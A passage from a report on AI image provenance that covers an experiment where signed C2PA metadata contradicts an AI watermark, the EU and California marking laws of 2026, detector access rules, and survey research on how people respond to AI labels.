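| Yes | No | Authenticated content | A signed photograph, or an AI picture with no readable watermark | 0 |
| Yes, declares AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | AI output with both signals in agreement | 500 |
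| Yes, does not declare AI | Yes | Authenticated fake | AI output with a misleading record | 2,000 |

### One picture, three answers

The researchers submitted one watermarked picture to the public Verify site three times. Without a manifest, the site reported no Content Credential. With the honest manifest, it identified the picture as AI-generated and named the model. With the incomplete manifest, it displayed the picture as human-edited and did not mention AI. The site did not check for the watermark. Its only warning, for both signed versions, was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer.

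The researchers point out that a trusted certificate would remove this warning, but they did not obtain one, and that part of the attack is harder than it sounds. They wrote the manifest's text themselves, whereas somebody using a commercial editing program normally cannot choose what it signs. The paper describes how an AI picture could pass through Adobe Photoshop and come out with a valid record of human edits. This is plausible, but they did not test Photoshop or any other commercial editor.

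The two signals also may not strictly contradict each other. A person can edit an AI picture, so a record of an edit and an AI watermark can both be correct. But the words "human-edited" can lead a viewer to the wrong conclusion. C2PA argued in its 2025 answers to common questions that a gap in the history is acceptable if people trust the signer, but a viewer of the Verify page would need to know about the gap to make that judgement.

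### What version 2.4 requires

*Authenticated Contradictions* attributes the problem to C2PA's standard, which it says does not require signers to declare an AI origin. This was only partly true even in March. C2PA (2024) had listed a compulsory "created" or "opened" action among the changes planned for version 2.1. By version 2.2, C2PA's implementation guidance also stated that new content must have a source type. The incomplete manifest printed in the paper has neither a "created" nor an "opened" action. If the signed files matched the printed version, Verify accepted a manifest that the standard did not allow.

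C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), published in July, explains how the rules of version 2.4 apply to three cases:

- A program that generates a new picture with AI must record a "created" action with a source type that signals AI.
- A program that uses AI to change an existing picture must record an "opened" action, then the change, and must include an AI source type for at least one later action or ingredient.
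- When a person edits an AI picture, the program records an "opened" action and marks the later edit as human.

The cropped city hall picture belongs to the third case. The editing program can record that AI made the ingredient (the file it opened), but this field is optional and useful only if the program has that information. A validator that finds an ingredient without a manifest records that ingredient's provenance as unknown and does not reject the file.

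Version 2.4 therefore prohibits the manifest in the experiment, but metadata and watermark can still contradict each other. A manifest with an "opened" action and a human edit would follow the rules, and nothing in it would cause a validator to report AI use. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) promotes a new assertion that records which model a signer used and how closely a person supervised it. The assertion only adds detail about AI use that the signer knows of and declares, so it cannot prevent this contradiction. C2PA released version 2.5 in October.

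### The joint check and its perfect score

The researchers propose a program that reads both signals and looks up the combination in the table. It sorted all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with conflicting signals. The watermark remained readable after all three kinds of processing. On average, 99.9 per cent of the bits matched before processing and 99.8 per cent after JPEG compression. The lowest match for any single picture was 90.2 per cent after the crop and 90.6 per cent after the imitation screenshot. Pictures without a watermark averaged 50.2 per cent.

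With margins this wide, a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The team had embedded the watermark, knew its bits, signed the manifests and written the rules for comparing them. The result shows that the comparison is easy to program and that PixelSeal survives mild processing, but it is much weaker evidence about pictures in circulation. For example, the simulated screenshot contained only the picture, unlike the whole-screen captures that defeated the paired watermark and fingerprint in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark.

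The most important gap is that the team tested no real photographs, signed or unsigned, so nobody knows how often the joint check would wrongly flag a genuine one. At the 0.1 per cent false positive rate that Google set for SynthID-O, a joint check of a million genuine signed photographs would report about 1,000 as authenticated fakes. If the same collection also held 1,000 AI pictures with misleading manifests, and the check caught them all, about half of its alarms would be wrong.

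This may already have happened to one photographer. In a bug report to Google, Tellerrandstories (2026) describes a photograph taken with a Canon camera and adjusted in Adobe Lightroom without generative AI. It had a valid manifest from Adobe, but Google's Gemini chatbot reported that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. The joint check would have classified the picture as an authenticated fake. This is the photographer's own account, and a single case cannot show how common such errors are.

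Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found a more systematic fault in July. When its staff uploaded several files to one Gemini chat, the answer about the first file affected the answer about the next. After an image without a watermark, Gemini failed to find the watermark in a video that had one. Several staff members reproduced the problem with different files. They suspected that the fault lay in the chatbot that relays the result, not in the detector. The verdict of a joint check that relied on Gemini's answers could therefore depend on what the editor had uploaded earlier in the same chat.

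The rule for recognising an honest manifest is also too narrow. The joint check looks only for the source type of a picture made entirely by a trained model. C2PA's guidance lists two other source types that signal AI, one for material enhanced by AI and one for composites with an AI element. Taken literally, the rule would classify a photograph with an openly declared AI retouch as an authenticated fake if the retouching tool had added a watermark. The researchers could fix this by accepting all three source types.

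### When the watermark is missing

If a forger removes the watermark before signing, or heavy processing destroys it, the misleading manifest is the only signal left. The joint check then classifies the picture as "authenticated content", along with genuine signed photographs, and reports no problem. The same happens if the generator never added a watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites a survey in which only 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

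The paper is inconsistent about how serious it is for an attacker to remove a signal. Its description of the attacker plays down the removal of either signal on the grounds that the absence would be visible. But genuine photographs don't have AI watermarks either, so nobody would notice a missing one. The limitations section acknowledges this and calls it arguably more dangerous than the contradiction. The researchers suggest adding classifiers as a third source of evidence, which would introduce the weaknesses that TrueMedia's material exposed.

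The joint check can therefore catch accidental contradictions and careless forgers, but not someone who prepares the picture properly. It also needs a file that still has its manifest. The researchers processed their pictures before signing them, which imitates what happens to a picture on its way to the editing program. If they had compressed the signed files, the hashes would no longer have matched. Since most social media platforms delete the manifest on upload, a platform would have to compare the signals when the file arrives. A reader who downloads the post later may find only the watermark, with no manifest to compare it with.

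### Tools that read both signals

When the paper came out, its authors knew of no working service that compared the two signals. OpenAI and Google have since built tools that read both. OpenAI's checking service returns separate results for the manifest and the SynthID watermark, without an overall verdict, and OpenAI tells developers to read each result independently.

We can work out from OpenAI's documentation how its tool would treat a ChatGPT picture that lost its original metadata and was then edited and signed in another company's program. The manifest result would be "not detected", because OpenAI did not issue the new manifest, but the result could still name the other company and report its signature as trusted. The watermark result would be "detected". Both results come in one response, so a developer could program the joint check from it. OpenAI's public page also reports which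 signals the tool found, so the misleading manifest would not hide the watermark.

Google (2026) announced in May that it would add Content Credentials checks to its products and bring these and SynthID checks to Search and Chrome. According to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026), the Gemini app could read C2PA records from the day of the announcement. Neither company seems to have published a rule for what its tool should show users when the metadata and watermark conflict. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real photographs or a second watermark.

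### Looking for a watermark before signing

The researchers would prefer to prevent the contradiction. They suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to look for existing watermarks before issuing a manifest. When the reader opened the city hall picture, the editing program would find the generator's mark and record it in the new manifest. The standard already has a place for this information, the optional source type on an ingredient without a manifest. C2PA could make the check a condition of its conformance programme, which would reach the right programs because tools outside it have difficulty getting a trusted certificate.

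The obstacle is access to the detectors. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's check covers material that its own AI tools made or edited. OpenAI's check is likewise limited to its own tools. An editing program would need a separate arrangement with each company whose watermark it was meant to read.

Many of these detectors run on their owners' servers, so a newspaper's editing program would have to send them each unpublished picture before saving it. This is unsuitable for pictures from confidential sources, and it would also prevent the program from signing offline. OpenAI accepts one file of up to 50 MiB per request and limits how many requests a customer can make, partly to prevent misuse.

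Publishing the detectors would solve this, but it would also let forgers test whether they had removed a mark. Simmons and Winograd (2024), who both work for the watermarking company Verance, argue in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* that the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh its benefits. They say that outsiders cannot properly test a secret method, that its owner must protect the secret for as long as old recordings circulate, and that AI can remove even secret marks. They recommend open watermarks that software treats as no more trustworthy than ordinary metadata. The mark would contain only a web address and a position in the recording, and would lead to a signed manifest that the software could verify.

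This design would make contradictions easier to resolve, because an editor could compare two signed, dated records instead of weighing one record against a detector's yes or no. But Simmons and Winograd also accept a file as soon as the manifest inside it validates, without checking the watermark, so their procedure would need an extra step to detect the conflict.

C2PA would also have to decide what a signing program does when it finds a watermark. If the program refused to sign, a false detection would stop a photographer from signing a genuine picture, and if it declared the picture AI-made, the signed metadata would be wrong. It would be safer for the program to record only that a named detector had found a particular watermark, without stating the picture's origin. A validator could then display that finding next to the list of edits.

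## EU and California laws that require several marking methods

Until 2026 most Western companies that marked AI output did so by choice. On 2 August 2026 the European Union and California both began to require marking. State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote California's law, called the coordination between the two governments unprecedented, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The experts who led the drafting of the European marking rules, quoted in Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect* (2026), also consider the two sets of rules aligned. Both sets of rules push companies to combine methods. The European rules explicitly call for two layers of marking, whereas California's law lists properties that no single method has.

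### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the EU market, must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The mark need not be visible. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, to tell the public openly about deepfakes and some AI-written text.

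The provider's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The article also allows for differences between kinds of content, the cost and the state of the art. It does not define the four qualities, but a code of practice that accompanies it explains them:

- Effective methods give people detection results that they can reach and understand.
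- Interoperable methods let people detect marks across different companies' systems, whichever technique each company uses.
- Robust methods go on working after ordinary processing and deliberate attacks.
- Reliable methods distinguish the system's output from other content accurately, for files of many lengths, sizes and subjects.

Signed metadata is interoperable but not robust, while good watermarks are fairly robust but seldom interoperable. A company that used only one of these methods would therefore fall short on robustness or interoperability.

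The EU changed the timetable for its marking rules nine days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed.

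### Two layers, with fingerprints and classifiers as extras

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, gives providers the detail. The Commission released the final version on 10 June and described it as voluntary in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 50(2) and show their compliance in some other way. For companies that sign, the European Commission (2026) promises that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

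Signatories must put at least two layers of marking on images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF. The first is metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and a timestamp. IPTC (2026) notes that the Code does not name C2PA, but says no other technology meets these criteria. C2PA may not fully meet them either, because the Code calls for the signed and time-stamped information to be "tamper-evident", and security researchers at UMBC replaced a C2PA timestamp without the validator detecting the change.

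The second layer is an invisible watermark that backs up the metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short texts need no mark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) puts the limit for short texts at 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The drafters accept that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable, and they let companies restrict the detectors for them to verified experts. This is prudent because text watermarks survive paraphrasing poorly. A single layer is also enough for products that can keep their output from leaving them, such as closed devices.

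Fingerprints are optional, and a company may not rely on them alone. An early draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields. In the final version, a company that uses either method must limit it to the system's output, give users control over what it stores, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. These conditions would also limit the very large registries in which fingerprints produce many false matches.

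Classifiers, which the Code calls forensic detection, are also optional. The drafters judged them not yet mature enough to meet the four qualities, which is consistent with the results on TrueMedia's material. A company may still offer one to detect its own output after somebody has removed the marks, and may restrict the results to verified experts.

The Code sets a demanding list of alterations that marks should withstand, including screenshots, cropping, rotation, translation of a text into another language and back, and filming a screen with a camera. Companies must also test against attempts to copy, remove or regenerate marks. But the Code sets no minimum score for these tests. Until the authorities recognise common benchmarks, companies use their own tests and can choose alterations that suit their watermarks. This choice matters because large crops and rotations defeated the combined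 methods in an independent benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues.

One rule in the Code is relevant to files whose metadata and watermark contradict each other. When a signatory's AI system transforms a file, it must keep the existing metadata where feasible. The rule protects an AI picture that still has its manifest when it reaches the next tool. But it would not help with the city hall picture, because the group chat had already stripped the manifest and the Code does not require the next tool to look for another company's watermark.

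### Reading other companies' marks

Signatories must also offer a free detector that covers every marking technique they use. The public must have access to the detector if they may see the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who send very large numbers of requests, but never to journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or regulators. The detector must show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. On request, it must also supply a signed report with a hash of the file, which would let a newspaper prove later what result the detector gave for a picture.

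An editor with a picture of unknown origin does not know which company's detector to use. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to deal with this for watermarks, in one of four ways:

- a common access method, through which one tool can send a query to the right company's detector;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content, like the one that Adobe and Digimarc have tested;
- a shared detector that a group of companies runs and others can join;
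- another solution that works as well.

Freshfields notes that the second draft made a publicly readable watermark compulsory. The final version is more flexible, but editors may face several incompatible solutions if companies choose different options. The drafters encourage signatories to cooperate on common standards, which the scheme would need to work as intended.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the marking section, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs. Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI were not on the list. Adobe co-founded C2PA, so a missing signature need not mean a company opposes marking. All five must still comply with Article 50(2) for any generator they offer in the EU.

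### California's law and its rewriting in September

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a sequence in which AI-made content would get labels first, then real recordings, and large platforms would have to display both kinds of label. Becker's bill, SB 942, introduced the first requirement in 2024. A second bill, AB 853, added the other two in October 2025 and delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2024).

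The original act required companies to put a hidden, or "latent", disclosure into every image, video or audio recording that their systems created. They also had to offer users the option of a visible, or "manifest", disclosure, which is unrelated to a C2PA manifest, and to provide a free public tool that could recognise their own output. These duties applied to generators with more than a million monthly users and did not cover text.

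The visible option was compulsory for less than two months. On 30 September the governor signed SB 1000, which took effect at once and removed that requirement. One reason may be that, according to the legislators' findings in the bill (CalMatters, 2026), conflicting visible and hidden information harms trust. The bill also removed the threshold of a million users, so the law now applies to anyone who produces a generator that the public can use in California. To make this manageable, a company may now send users to another organisation's checking tool instead of building its own.

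Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes two other changes. The hidden disclosure must still give the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, but it must now also indicate whether the system created the content or only altered it. "Minor" changes, such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the colour, no longer require a disclosure. Both changes make it harder to discredit a genuine photograph by passing it through an AI tool. Brightening the sky would not trigger a disclosure, and changing a face in the stadium crowd would trigger one that described the picture as altered.

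TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the act does not name C2PA. The act also does not require a particular number of marking methods, but its criteria are hard to meet with only one. The disclosure must follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards, which suits signed metadata. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", which metadata is not. A watermark is harder to remove but cannot hold all the required facts. The act lets companies supply those facts through a link to a permanent website. The law therefore favours a combination much like durable Content Credentials.

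### Platforms in 2027, cameras and phones in 2028

From 1 January 2027 the law will also apply to social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. AB 2713, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 1000, rewrote these duties before they began. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). A large platform will have to:

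- look for provenance data in, attached to or associated with the content it distributes;
- show users clearly whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or as captured by a device;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download;
- not knowingly strip the data, as far as this is technically feasible.

The last duty could apply to the app on which the city hall picture arrived. Under the law, a messaging service is a mass messaging platform if users can send content to more than 100 people at once, and many group chats allow that. If the app is large enough, it will have to stop knowingly deleting the record that could have answered the editor's question.

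The duties cover only data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. That clearly includes C2PA manifests and probably IPTC's unsigned field, so platforms that checked only one of them during Indicator's March audit may have to read both. A company's private watermark, such as SynthID, probably falls outside the rule. A platform could then comply without checking for SynthID, even though it is the mark most likely to remain on a picture that has already passed through another app.

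AB 2713 does not require platforms to keep or display personal information, an exemption that would protect people such as WITNESS's documentary film-maker. This fits awkwardly with the duty to preserve signatures, because a platform that wanted to delete a name would have to redact it in its own new manifest.

From January 2027, sites that offer generators for download also may not knowingly provide one that fails to add the required disclosures.

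The rule for cameras, phones and voice recorders starts on 1 January 2028 and covers only devices first produced for sale in California from that date. They must embed a hidden disclosure by default, with the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. This could affect Apple, because photographers must choose to turn on Reference Image. But the section on cameras does not require a signature or a mark that is difficult to remove, so a manufacturer could argue that the ordinary metadata cameras have written for decades is enough. If the state agreed, the rule would add very little to what editors can already check.

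| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking duty begins for new systems | Hidden disclosure, optional visible disclosure and free checking tool for large generators |
| 30 September 2026 | | Duties extend to smaller generators, visible option ends |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty extends to older systems | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Duties begin for large platforms and for sites that host generators |
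| 2 February 2027 | Signatories' watermark detectors must be interoperable | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Duties begin for new cameras, phones and recorders |

California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue under the act. A company that went a year without a checking tool would owe about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The sum would be far higher if a court treated every unmarked picture as a separate violation.

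### China, India and South Korea

China has gone further on visible labels. Since September 2025, its labelling measures have required companies to add both visible labels and metadata, and platforms to check uploads for both. If a platform finds no metadata and no user declaration but detects other traces of AI, it must label the item as suspected AI content. A classifier's guess can therefore lead to a public label, although the EU's drafters did not consider classifiers ready for that use.

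India's rules, in force since February 2026, put more of the duty on uploaders and platforms. Large social media companies must ask users whether an item is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires that users be told they are looking at AI output. The South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

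### Thirteen companies and six detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS checked whether thirteen companies had the detectors that the new laws called for. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the investigators chose companies whose generators exceeded California's threshold in data from the web-traffic firms Semrush or Similarweb. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the avatar maker Synthesia and the music generator Suno. The investigators looked for each company's public detector and ran 243 tests in all.

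Seven of the thirteen companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The other five detectors each missed at least one, so they can fail at the only task the laws require of them, although this result does not give their error rates.

Indicator noted that the missing detectors seemed to break California's law, because the companies had more than a million users and the duty had already taken effect. It was less clear whether they broke EU law, because in August systems already on the market still had four months to comply. SB 1000 has since made the Californian duty easier to meet by letting companies link to somebody else's tool, if that tool can read their hidden disclosures.

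### Asking for marks that nobody can remove

In their study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues object that the requirement to make marks "extraordinarily difficult to remove" is not feasible to meet. The evidence supports them, since metadata is easy to delete and regeneration attacks can remove faint watermarks.

The law requires these disclosures only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and SB 1000 kept that condition when it added "or tamper with" to the standard. In their findings, the legislators ask for less than the rule does. They call for provenance information that is "resilient to common transformations", such as compression during upload, and accept that the technology is still developing. A court that read the rule in light of those findings would probably accept a watermark that survives ordinary sharing, even if an expert can remove it.

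Microsoft's objection is therefore right about the law's literal wording, but it does not show that the law demands the impossible. Companies do have reason to complain of uncertainty, because neither the act nor the findings indicate how much resistance is enough. A company also cannot tell in advance whether the attorney general will compare its mark with the best one available or with what it can afford. The EU's drafters had the same problem and left companies to run their own tests, which regulators can review.

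A vague standard can become stricter as watermarks improve, without a new vote. Legislators wanted a law that was "adaptive and technologically agnostic". A fixed list of alterations would have been clearer, but companies might have designed their marks to withstand only those alterations.

### A public detector in the wrong hands

Young and colleagues' other objection is that the free checking tool lets an opponent find out whether an attempt to remove a watermark has worked. The opponent can submit altered copies until the tool no longer finds the mark, and then publish the least damaged copy that goes undetected. Somebody who copies a company's watermark onto a genuine photograph can likewise confirm that the tool accepts it.

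California's act has always let companies limit access to their detectors to protect their generators' security, and SB 1000 extended this to preventing malicious use of the detectors. The EU's Code encourages limits on the number of requests, and requires companies to protect the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. These limits can stop an attacker who needs thousands of queries to work out how a watermark is built, but they are much less useful against one who already has a working method and needs a few queries to confirm it.

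The privacy rules make misuse harder to spot. The clearest sign of an opponent would be a long series of slightly different copies of one picture. In the EU, signatories must delete each submission as soon as they have checked it, though they may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. California forbids companies to require personal information for access, or to keep more of it than is strictly necessary to comply with the act. A company can still count requests, but it would struggle to recognise an opponent who spreads them over several connections. The rules are justified because journalists may submit unpublished pictures from confidential sources.

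Restricting the detector to trusted partners, as Young and colleagues prefer for classifiers, would reduce the risk but shut out most of the public. For watermarks, legislators were right to choose public access, because the public cannot read a mark without the official detector, while an opponent can still remove one without it, though with less certainty. Companies can reduce the harm by giving the public a plain yes or no and reserving scores and technical details for verified users. The EU's Code recommends something similar, mainly to avoid confusing people.

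### Beyond the reach of both laws

Supporters have high hopes for these laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation among the harms of synthetic content on large platforms. Becker compares the hidden disclosure to a "nutrition list" that tells consumers what went into a picture. The comparison fits companies that want to keep their customers, but the people behind most scams and disinformation don't want to disclose how their content was made.

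Such people can use an open-weight generator and disable its marking. Both laws cover developers who release these generators to the public, but the EU's Code asks open-source developers only to warn users in the documentation against tampering with metadata. California's original law would have required companies to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled the hidden disclosure. SB 1000 narrowed this requirement to licensees the company can identify, and open-weight developers usually don't know who downloads their models. SB 1000 also explicitly exempts companies from monitoring what licensees do.

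California's rule for hosting sites may make generators that don't mark their output harder to find after January 2027. But it applies only to sites that know a system does not comply, and it does not affect copies people already have. People could also download the files from a foreign site that ignores the law.

The EU's separate duty to label deepfakes does not close the gap. It binds deployers, which under the AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The person who made the picture of smoke over the city hall as a joke would therefore have had no duty under Article 50(4) to label it. A professional propagandist would have that duty but also good reason to ignore it. The EU's marking rules also impose few duties on platforms. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, so the record can still be lost on upload even if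 the generator's provider has met all its EU duties.

If the laws succeed with everyone except those who deliberately avoid marking, the remaining unmarked fakes will become rarer and harder to suspect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, that 90 per cent of the synthetic ones keep a readable mark, and that only 2 per cent of the authentic ones carry a credential. Then 20 synthetic and 784 authentic pictures have neither, so a picture with neither has only a 2.5 per cent chance of being synthetic. That average would mislead an editor who received a picture from someone with a motive to deceive, because the 20 would include the fakes whose makers deliberately avoided marking.

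## How people respond to credentials and AI labels

The new laws will put more labels and signed records in front of people who would never visit a verification site. Whether this reduces false belief depends on how people interpret accurate, clearly visible signals. Researchers have mostly tested this in online surveys, by showing people mock social media posts with and without the signals and asking what they believe.

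### A record of edits beside the picture

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of Content Credentials. The researchers showed 595 people in the United States and Britain nine images and videos, each with a claim attached, in an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated on five-point scales how far they trusted each item and how far they agreed with its claim. The researchers then explained how to open a panel with the item's provenance record, and participants rated the same items again. One of the five researchers worked for the BBC and two for Adobe, both founding members of C2PA.

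The panels helped most with two deceptive composites, each made by combining several pictures. The panels for these composites showed the original pictures. Agreement with the false claim fell by 0.92 points for the composite on a lifestyle subject and by 0.82 points for the one on a national subject.

Four other items were unaltered pictures and videos on similar subjects, two of them with false claims attached. For these four, the panels did not bring ratings closer to the truth on average. One of the study's examples is a genuine photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano, with a caption claiming that the meteor fell in. A record of who took and resized the photograph does not show whether that claim is true.

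About half the participants saw the word "incomplete" or "invalid" on some panels. "Incomplete" meant that somebody had edited the file with software that does not support the standard, and "invalid" meant that somebody had tampered with the record. Agreement with the true claim in one genuine news article fell by 1.16 points more when the article had an invalid record than when it had an ordinary one. For another genuine article, an incomplete record reduced agreement by 0.43 points. The invalid mark therefore reduced agreement with a true claim more than the panels reduced agreement with the claim in either deceptive composite.

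Genuine files often end up with faulty records. The Arizona election picture's record, for example, stopped validating within a year. Participants treated a fault in the record as a fault in the picture, and some asked for traffic-light colours to tell them what to trust. The iPhone app Origin Lens already uses green and red, which may lead users to make the same mistake. These findings are the best experimental support so far for Microsoft researchers' advice to show the public only high-confidence results.

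The panels would probably have less effect, whether helpful or harmful, on a real platform. Participants had just learned how the panels worked, and a couple wrote that they would not have noticed the icon otherwise.

### Labels on AI pictures that support false claims

Most platforms show a short AI label instead of a full provenance record. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several label wordings on Americans, using only misleading AI-made pictures. Every wording reduced belief. "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27.

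In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI pictures, and asked whether the event in each had taken place. One group saw no labels. The others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI pictures. Both labels lowered belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 0.3 standard deviations, with no measurable difference between them. The provenance panels had moved belief in the composites by about a fifth of the scale, more than twice as far. Showing people how a fake was made may persuade them better than a label does, but the two experiments differ too much to prove it.

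Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment, surveying 1,354 people in the United States and the EU for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Each participant judged 24 news-like posts, six for each combination of an AI or human-made picture with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw correct ones, and the last saw wrong ones on a third of the posts. When a false claim came with an AI picture, 82.1 per cent of answers were correct without a label and 84.9 per cent with one. Labels had little room to improve accuracy because most people rejected these claims anyway.

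People found more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy but engaged with the pictures just as much, according to *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025). A platform could therefore improve its labels without doing much to slow the spread of fake pictures.

AI labels seem to have the least effect on arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages*, the messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them did not reduce the effect. This is reasonable, since an argument can be good no matter who wrote it, whereas a picture of a fire is evidence only if a camera recorded a real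 fire.

### True claims, and pictures without a label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues could also measure what labels did to the other posts. Their statistical model implies roughly these changes for a typical participant and post:

| Picture | Claim | Correct answers when the feed had labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Up about 3 percentage points |
| AI-made | True | Down about 5 points |
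| Human-made | False | Down about 3 points |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

Labels made people reject more claims with AI pictures, including true ones, and accept more false claims with ordinary photographs. The researchers summarise this with a measure of how well people distinguish true claims from false ones. If H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims that the same person accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

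d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A person who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but the score should have risen if the labels helped people judge.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports much of this with two larger experiments, with a total of 11,044 participants. Labels on AI pictures reduced people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the posts were true. When only some AI pictures had labels, people also judged the unlabelled ones to be more authentic.

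Other studies complicate this result. *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed what people thought about a political picture's origin but not whether they thought it true, and found only limited evidence that unlabelled pictures benefited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British survey, found that labels made people think a text less accurate but did not significantly change their support for the policy it discussed. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which disclosing AI's role made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible. People may trust a machine's scientific knowledge but not its account of an event, though this is a guess.

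The gain in belief for unlabelled pictures is less worrying in the German experiment. It was 0.019 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a fifth of the direct effect of labelling. Belief in genuine photographs rose by 0.024, and this extra belief was correct because they all showed real events. Belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. If a platform labelled one AI picture in three, as in Indicator's first audit, two unlabelled pictures would gain about 0.01 each for every labelled picture that lost 0.09, so belief in AI pictures would still fall overall. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that even a small gain could matter across a whole platform, because platforms are unlikely to label everything they should.

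### How viewers read a label, or its absence

These patterns make sense if viewers treat the label as a judgement on the claim. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held discussions with 18 people, half of whom said an AI label would make them see the content more negatively. Experiments with headlines suggest a further reason, that readers assume AI wrote the whole article.

The opposite mistake has a parallel in research on fact-checking. When some false headlines have warnings, people assume that the others have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer another explanation, that labels draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

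In the fact-checking research, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as "Verified". Content Credentials on genuine photographs could play a similar role, and YouTube already labels some videos "Captured with a camera". But this kind of label confirms only how somebody made the recording, and viewers who confuse origin with truth would probably take it as proof that the caption is true.

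People can often open the details for a fuller explanation, but they usually spend only a few seconds on a post. Many participants in the discussions had not noticed labels on platforms that already used them. Few mentioned metadata when the researchers asked how a platform might identify AI pictures.

### From a survey to a feed

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size on Instagram or TikTok. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify false claims and placed the label in the corner of the picture, whereas YouTube often puts it in a description that viewers must expand. The posts in the survey had no likes or comments, and the researchers blurred the account names, so participants lacked cues that they would normally use. These conditions probably exaggerated the labels' effects.

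The mix of posts was also unusual, with half of the pictures AI-made and half of the claims false. When only one post in a hundred is labelled, people may conclude nothing from the missing label on the other 99, or they may conclude that the platform checks everything. Neither the German experiment nor the one by Höltervennhoff and colleagues varied the share of labelled posts, so their results don't show which response is more likely.

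Both teams recruited their participants through the survey site Prolific, and most were young and well educated. They also answered immediately. A label could have a different effect after months of use, as people learn how often it is wrong or stop noticing it.

### How much misleading content AI makes

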